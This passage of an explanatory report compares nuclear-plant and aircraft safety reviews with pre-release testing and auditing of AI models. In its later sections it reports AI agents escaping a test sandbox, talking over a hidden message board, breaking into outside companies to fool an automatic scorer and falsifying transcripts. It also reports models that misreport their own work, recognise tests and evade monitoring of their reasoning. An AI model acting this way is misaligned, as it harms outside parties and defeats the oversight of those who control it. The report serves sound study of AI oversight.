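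A regulator can also improve reviews by responding to an accident at one plant with a specific check at every similar plant. This helps catch hazards that one organisation knows about and another doesn't. It takes little effort because inspectors already know where to look. When this approach fails, it is usually because a warning doesn't lead to action, as with the NRC's warnings about blocked pump strainers and boric acid.

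Reserving part of each inspection for such lessons makes them harder to ignore. In the 2015 pilot, inspectors had to choose one to three of the 10 to 17 components based on reports of trouble, and the 2025 procedure required at least one such sample. Under the 2026 procedure, a manager decides whether to include any. Obadina and Siwy report in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that how well an operator learns from other plants has also become an optional subject in the NRC's yearly follow-up of selected problems.

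### Deciding in advance when to stop

All of these features produce evidence of hazards, but at Davis-Besse and Fukushima people had such evidence and did not act on it in time. A written stop rule states in advance what evidence will require a plant to shut down, so that nobody has to persuade others to close it while it is earning money.

Nuclear plants already have such rules for equipment. When operators find a fault in a safety system, they must decide whether the system can still do its job. If it cannot, the licence may limit how long the reactor can keep running. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), inspectors check at least 13 of these decisions a year at a plant with one reactor.

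The leak rule at Davis-Besse was of little use while the reactor was running. A better rule would rely on something operators can measure without shutting the reactor down. For example, it might require them to shut down and search for the leak if unexplained leakage stays at twice its usual level for a month. That rule would have shut down Davis-Besse more than two years before workers found the hole.

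That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. The same rule would also shut down plants with nothing worse than a dripping valve, and at the electricity price assumed earlier, each day of a false alarm would cost Davis-Besse about $600,000. The evidence for stop rules comes from disasters where no good rule was in place, and no study has counted the unnecessary shutdowns that stricter rules would cause.

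### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

In Britain, operators of many dangerous systems have to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim, such as "the aircraft is safe to fly", rests on narrower claims, for instance that a fuel leak cannot reach anything hot. Each narrower claim needs support from tests, calculations or experience, and a reviewer can challenge any step. In principle, a safety case is a good way to bring together a hazard's history, its analysis and the decision about it.

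On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct in a bay beside one of the tanks. The duct had been a danger for decades, and later modifications had increased the danger.

The Nimrod's manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it the best opportunity to find the flaw. BAE Systems had listed the aircraft's hazards and was supposed to assess each one. When it presented the work as complete in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The ministry's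 team accepted the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, raised no effective objection.

Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. A warning also went unheeded during this period, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that carelessness is not the only cause. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she writes that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She recommends that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe, and start early enough to change the design.

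Defenders of safety cases reply that every approval rests on some argument, and that an explicit argument can at least be criticised. John Rushby, a computer scientist who works on certification, has made the first point about aircraft standards, where the reasons for many requirements are never written down. Defenders have also adopted part of Leveson's remedy by requiring authors to record and answer the strongest objections to each claim. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to shorten them and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would start with the danger.

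The Nimrod accident alone does not settle whether safety cases are a flawed method. Its safety case left most of the hazards unresolved, so a careful reader could have seen that it was unfinished without a better theory of argument. The 737 MAX went through a system based more on detailed rules than on safety cases, and its reviewers also accepted a reassuring document. Leveson's account of confirmation bias is convincing, but it applies to anyone who has to justify a decision already half made. A safety case seems most useful when someone has the job of finding its flaws, and the time and authority to do so.

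### When more safety makes things worse

The most serious objection to thorough review is that it may do harm. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a 1987 article, argued that regulators had made plants more dangerous in some ways by adding one safety measure after another. Each measure was sensible alone, but they affected one another:

- Insulation protects workers from hot pipes and hides the cracks in them.
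- Braces that protect pipes in an earthquake also stop them from expanding freely, so the pipes suffer more stress each time the reactor heats up. An NRC inspector said that four such devices had become 4,000 or 5,000.
- Filling the reactor building with nitrogen prevents hydrogen from burning, but anyone who goes in to inspect the equipment needs breathing apparatus.
- Frequent test starts can wear out the diesel generators that the tests are meant to prove reliable.

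Their most dramatic example was Chernobyl, where operators disabled several protective systems in order to test an emergency power supply.

Nichols and Wildavsky also thought that detailed rules overwhelmed the inspectors. One NRC manager told them he could not have looked at even 1% of the work on the two construction sites he covered. When inspectors did find a serious combination of faults, they had to report it as a list of minor violations, and the operator concluded that the inspectors were being petty. Nichols and Wildavsky wanted fewer specifications and more general performance standards.

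The examples are persuasive about individual measures, but the article doesn't estimate whether the rules as a whole made plants safer or less safe. The examples are also stronger evidence against extra equipment and testing than against review, because an engineer who follows one system from end to end is well placed to notice that a brace hides a crack. The argument applies to review when the review becomes a long list of small items, because time spent on the list can't be spent looking for problems that nobody has asked about.

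### Choosing by risk

Risk-informed inspection is the NRC's answer to that problem. Analysts use a computer model of the plant to estimate how often its core would be damaged, then change one component at a time. Two of the measures in the NRC's procedures are

risk achievement worth = core damage frequency if the component has failed / normal frequency

risk reduction worth = normal frequency / frequency if the component never fails

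Inspectors should give priority to a component that scores at least 1.3 on the first measure or 1.005 on the second. If the normal frequency is 20 per million years and a failed pump raises it to 30, the pump scores 1.5 on the first measure and gets priority. A pump that raises it only to 21 scores 1.05, so inspectors probably won't give it priority unless it meets the threshold on the second measure.

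This is clearly better than spreading inspectors evenly, but the model doesn't account for undetected design errors. According to the 2015 pilot procedure, it assumes that safety systems are capable of doing their job. If an unnoticed calculation error means that two pumps would fail together in a flood, the model will rank both too low. Some inspections chosen without the model are therefore worth keeping, even if most find nothing.

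### The NRC's changes since 2025

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, added deadlines of 18 months for the NRC's decisions on new reactors and 12 months for those on licence renewals. If the NRC is late, the fees it can recover will be limited, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The order also directs the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its inspections. Supporters can fairly say that delay can also do harm, since a coal plant may keep running if a reactor isn't built.

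The cut in routine inspection followed, along with many smaller changes. NRC staff folded the separate flood-protection inspection into two others and reduced the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which ate through the reactor head at Davis-Besse. They proposed checking several parts of emergency planning every two years instead of annually, and doing one of the radiation inspections remotely. By 2028, operators will lead the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, while the NRC observes, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026).

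A final NRC rule from October 2026 lets commercial reactor license applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. The agency says it will still review each design independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. One commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

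The staff's case for the cuts is partly persuasive. Findings above the lowest risk level have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014, although changed security thresholds account for some of the drop. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, reported for CNN that the NRC's acting head of reactor regulation told employees that inspections of mature programmes such as radiation protection "don't yield a lot of safety benefit". An NRC staff member told Nilsen that the agency had made significant safety findings that plants had missed. The staff member thought more problems might be overlooked with fewer inspections, but did not expect the reduction to lead to another major accident.

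The NRC is less well prepared to find out whether it is right. It had planned to review its engineering inspections after their first four-year cycle, but about three years in, it replaced them and suspended the review. It will now assess the new inspections 24 months after they start. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress asked what decline in safety would make the NRC restore a requirement it had dropped. The commissioners had said only that staff could adjust the programme if they saw "a significant decline in safety performance". A design error that matters only in an earthquake may not cause a visible decline until one happens.

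### Do shorter reviews miss more?

There is little direct evidence that longer inspections find more hazards. In the bridge trials, inspectors who took longer tended to find more, but they chose their own pace, so they may have found more because they were more careful, not because they spent more time.

The pandemic provides a rough test for nuclear plants. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of problems identified by NRC inspectors fell much more steeply than the number revealed by equipment trouble, and it rose more steeply afterwards. We would expect this pattern if inspectors had been missing problems. But the NRC also changed its criteria during those years, and nearly all the findings were minor.

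Nichols and Wildavsky wanted less detailed regulation, but they report one piece of evidence for the other side. After Three Mile Island, the NRC moved inspectors to urgent new work and admitted completing only about 30% of its required inspections. Nichols and Wildavsky thought this might have contributed to a leak at the Indian Point plant in 1982, but a possible link to one leak is very weak evidence.

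Researchers have tested the effect of deadlines more closely in medicine. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a US review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. Officials at the drug regulator disputed some of the data. The drugs that took until the deadline may also have been harder to judge, so rushing may not have caused the safety problems. Still, the study is a reason to watch what the NRC approves in the seventeenth month of a review, close to its deadline.

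There is also some evidence against longer reviews. None of the more serious findings about corrective action programmes came from the NRC's team inspections. The NRC has since cut the team visit to between 64 and 81 hours every three years, according to its *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026). Given that record, the loss may be small.

### What an inspection has to prevent

Nobody knows how many accidents an hour of inspection prevents, but we can ask how many it would have to prevent to be worth the money. The NRC's cut in engineering inspections saves about 222 inspection hours a year at each site. If each hour costs $300 for the inspector and another $600 for the operator's staff to answer questions and find documents, the cut saves about $200,000 a year per site.

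If core damage would cost $100 billion, as assumed earlier for Davis-Besse, the old inspections were worth keeping if they lowered the yearly chance of core damage by more than 2 in a million. That is a 2% reduction for a site with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a 20% reduction for one with a risk of 1 in 100,000. A 20% reduction is a lot to expect from a few weeks of reading calculations. An accident like Three Mile Island, where the reactor building held in most of the radioactive material, would cost far less than $100 billion.

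The value of a 175-hour inspection therefore depends on which plants still have serious design errors. Most of the 1997 reports came from a few plants, and if that is still true, the inspection will be well worth the time at a handful of sites and wasted at most others. The new procedure lets managers choose the subject of each inspection to suit the plant, but every site gets about the same number of hours.

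## What have reviews of AI systems before release caught and missed?

The operator of a US nuclear plant needs the NRC's permission before loading fuel, but an American company can release a new AI model without a federal licence. The leading developers still run pre-deployment evaluations, in which they look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and dangerous behaviour, such as misleading users about what the model has done. In September 2026, tests like these led OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to cancel a release. Two months earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them.

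### Who tests a model, and for how long

Developers do most of the testing. OpenAI and Google combine automated tests with red-teaming, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. For some tests, developers switch the safeguards off to find the limits of what a model can do. They describe the results in a system card, a public report on the model.

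Government testers get less time. In June 2026 an executive order told US agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, although a bill introduced in November would require government review, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the scheme by early August. Five weeks later the White House had still not published the details, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge how thorough the tests were.

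The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing safety reports on AI systems, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The institute published the results in late September, after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra. OpenAI may have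 seen them earlier, but it did not need the institute's approval to release the model.

Outside evaluators depend on the access a company offers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had access to internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also spent six days at OpenAI after the July break-in. Neither was a pre-release review of a particular model.

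The company that builds a model also sets the safety standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release it. When OpenAI released its o3 model, it said that its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results on the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2025).

### From test to decision: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. A model at the Critical level for hacking can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company first thought GPT-6 Astra might reach this level, ran more tests, and confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had.

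OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI ran tests designed for the High level of AI self-improvement, its term for the use of AI to advance AI research, and concluded that Astra had reached that level and Sol had not. According to the commentator thezvi, whose *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card at length, OpenAI had never before released a model at that level. Before releasing both models, the company applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and strengthened its internal security.

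The test result determined how much protection the model needed, much as a stronger expected earthquake requires stronger pipe supports. It did not count against the release. The decision to release was therefore sound only if the safeguards worked, and thezvi doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

The tests also caught a smaller problem. Both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI partly fixed this by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

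### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. The model also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but no report names the evaluations.

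GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, but it was also better at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to make a model persistent and still keep it within its permitted limits. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the faults and keep working on the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

In this case, the testers looked in the right place and recognised the problem, and someone with the power to stop the release did so on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference. At Davis-Besse and Fukushima, the people with that power acted too late. Because stopping the release was a setback for OpenAI, the case is fairly good evidence that internal tests can change a decision.

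It is weaker evidence about the standard OpenAI applied, because the company did not publish the scores or say what score would have been good enough. Comparing a model with its predecessor can also miss a fault that both share.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although the company's tests had shown that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer fault may have been milder, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept this kind of fault. Telling which would require comparable scores for all three models.

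### A break-in during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, able to use tools and take many steps without a person's help. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

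OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release. Even a thorough review just before release would have come too late for the other model, and the research model would never have had one.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several earlier signs of trouble.

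| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
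| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert warned of unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face |

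The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its role if the agents had not attacked those systems.

The incident included all three kinds of miss. During training, the research model had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe the systems around it, but reviewers did not examine this at the time, and OpenAI measured it only afterwards, when it reviewed old records. On 27 June, responders examined the agents' activity but did not recognise how dangerous it was, much like the inspectors who saw rust at Davis-Besse. The warning in May was closest to the third kind, since a team had noticed the behaviour but nobody stopped it.

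The restart on 7 July is harder to classify. Staff knew that the earlier takeover was serious, and they fixed the weaknesses they had found. But they did not deal with the agents' tendency to look for others, and the agents soon found another.

OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response, but notes that it is saying so with hindsight. That caution is fair for the June alert, because an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless to judge the response. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for restarting the tests two days after finding an administrator-level takeover.

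The test itself was also flawed. ExploitGym's creators said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Checking the tasks beforehand could have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat, although some impossible tasks are hard to identify without many attempts.

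### What METR could check

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the incident at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

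OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the main reason for a similar attack.

METR's investigation concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and its task was to explain how the models behaved. It did not cover OpenAI's internal investigation, OpenAI's planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account to understand why staff let the tests continue.

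The records were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two statements may refer to different records, but they leave some doubt about how far investigators can trust a transcript.

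METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the text mentions any important removals. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but this pressure resembles the one on auditors in Gujarat who wanted repeat work.

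A full investigation would also cover what in the training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Other incidents during testing and training

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The hazard was in the test setup, which reviewers either did not examine or approved without recognising the mistake. In September, Anthropic revealed a fourth incident.

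OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in its network controls and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring worked much better this time and raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the run, according to Mint. Earlier checks had not covered the gap, and the slow stop was a mild case of recognising a hazard without acting quickly enough.

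OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control would have made no difference on 27 June, because staff decided that no order was necessary.

In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind. It advises developers to assess the risks before starting a training run or an evaluation, and to begin only when their leaders are satisfied, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance also defines "near miss", which should help companies record warnings like those of May and June. Four days earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had issued guidance on gaps in training and evaluation, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier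 AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and may never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper reports that rules for governing internal deployment appeared to be absent at the time.

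Developers have since begun to fill this gap. The GPT-6.2 system card has a section on internal deployment, and OpenAI now requires safety cases during training, with evidence that the model behaves as intended. But OpenAI's employees can give a model access to source code, internal messages and much of the internet, which the company acknowledges increases the risk, according to IT之家. Cancelling a release does not by itself prevent employees from using a model this way. In explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain referred to the high standard for models released to users.

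METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how a system card can be incomplete. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included unreleased models. The difference is small given METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but including unreleased models also affects whether Anthropic has reached its own safety thresholds. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read the results as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

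METR had much deeper access here than in the six-day investigation at OpenAI, but outsiders can check less of the result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

### When the hardest tasks are too easy

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a success rate of about 50%, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

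If a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks in a test, its time horizon could be 20 hours or 200. The test then gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the reviewers have not examined any danger that appears only in longer tasks.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A program can check whether code works, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

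Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart exaggerates what models can do in practice. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks inside OpenAI that its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on the chart predicted. This is a strong objection to using the chart to predict how soon AI will do most research. It is less reassuring about hacking, because models do best on tasks with a clear result, and an attempt to break into a computer usually has one.

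### When the model recognises the test

Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could, and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to thezvi, OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rules in those. Testers will see it break the rules in only 1% of tests, the same rate as for a model that really breaks them in 1% of tasks. They cannot tell the more hazardous model from the safer one, even though they tested the right behaviour.

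In preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after the July break-in, a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and tools that OpenAI uses in its products. Awareness of being tested may explain only part of this effect, or none of it. The result is encouraging for users of those products, but it also means that a good score in one setting is weak evidence about behaviour in another.

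A model that knows it is being tested may look safer than it is, but it may also look more dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and many behaved badly to fool the scorer. OpenAI also found that models that think more about how a test works obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that a bad result exaggerates the danger.

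In December 2026 OpenAI said that it combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Fixed tests cover only problems someone has already thought of, and the agents cannot show how often a problem occurs in ordinary work. Monitoring relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

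Developers can also make a test more like the situations in which models have misbehaved. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a test of whether the model leaves alone a honeypot (a planted temptation) while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. This is close to the conditions of July, but a model could also pass because it recognised the trap.

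## Which lessons carry over to AI reviews and audits, and which do not?

An AI developer that tests its own model before release has much the same conflict of interest as Boeing had with MCAS. Researchers and lawmakers have looked to older industries for a remedy, and many favour outside audits. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

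### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should check leading AI companies' safety and security claims against information the companies keep secret. They sort these audits into four AI assurance levels, based on how much other people can rely on the result. At level 1, auditors take the company's word for most of what they cannot test, while at level 4 they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

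| Level | What auditors can see | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one model, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Parts of the inside of key systems, samples of training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
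| 3, high | All models and training data, any decision, internal messages about safety | Several years | Several million a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites visited at short notice | Continuous | Several million a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors give the model tasks and read its answers and written reasoning. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and they would not learn of a model the company had failed to mention.

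Level 2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and ask staff how they really make decisions. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. These steps should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they may miss a problem outside the sample or a long-running effort to hide something.

At level 3, the auditors can investigate anything that worries them, and they watch large training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the company must pay them. Level 4 adds protection against anyone determined to cheat, such as testing samples of computer chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need checks this strict if they ever agreed on AI safety rules.

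They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. Their dates for the higher levels depended on large investments starting soon, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for METR or other organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to gain from more auditing. Still, they are frank about what each level would miss.

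The most useful warning for AI audits is that auditors can correctly assess what they examined and still misjudge the company. They might approve a public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. The company might also connect a model to new tools after the audit, or link it to other software that leads it to help with something it would refuse in a conversation. Or it might protect its product well but neglect the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors had tested.

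The July break-in at Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so even a flawless level 1 audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

### When should a government do the audit itself?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine existing audit systems, most of them American, for lessons on AI audits. It divides an audit into designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, the information was sensitive, or checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, the government is heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices,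 private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government assesses the auditors.

Advanced AI meets all four conditions, at least for some tests. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could audit management and computer security and run tests that need only a model's answers.

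The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure which systems work. Its account of aviation shows the limits of this approach. The FAA may have been formally responsible for every step, but it had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. A government that copies the formal arrangement without hiring enough specialists may end up relying on the company being audited.

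Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The US government's AI testing centre has $10 million a year, enough for 40 people at $250,000 each in salary and equipment. Private auditors are scarce too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely.

### The rules at the end of 2026

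Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the law's heaviest duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework explaining how it judges and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance.

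Companies must publish a redacted summary of each audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that state officials will receive the full report, but Hunton's wording leaves open whether they will see only a redacted one. Officials could not question a conclusion if the company had removed the evidence for it.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. These firms may be able to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but judging whether a model is safe takes different skills.

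New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 also require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither law requires a yearly audit.

There is no comparable federal law. At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. It was still undecided who would pay the evaluators and how much they would see.

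Under all these American arrangements, the company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor cannot stop a release. The Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the law's top category and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The European Union has stronger powers. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that the EU's AI Act also has a lower threshold, at 10²⁵ calculations. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts. It can then ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. Because the Commission chooses the evaluator, companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, a practice that made environmental audits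 in Gujarat unreliable.

A safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board can delay a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of the company, the committee's chair testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. The group adds that few details are public about when or why the committee made these requests.

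### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The two companies have since made quite different arrangements.

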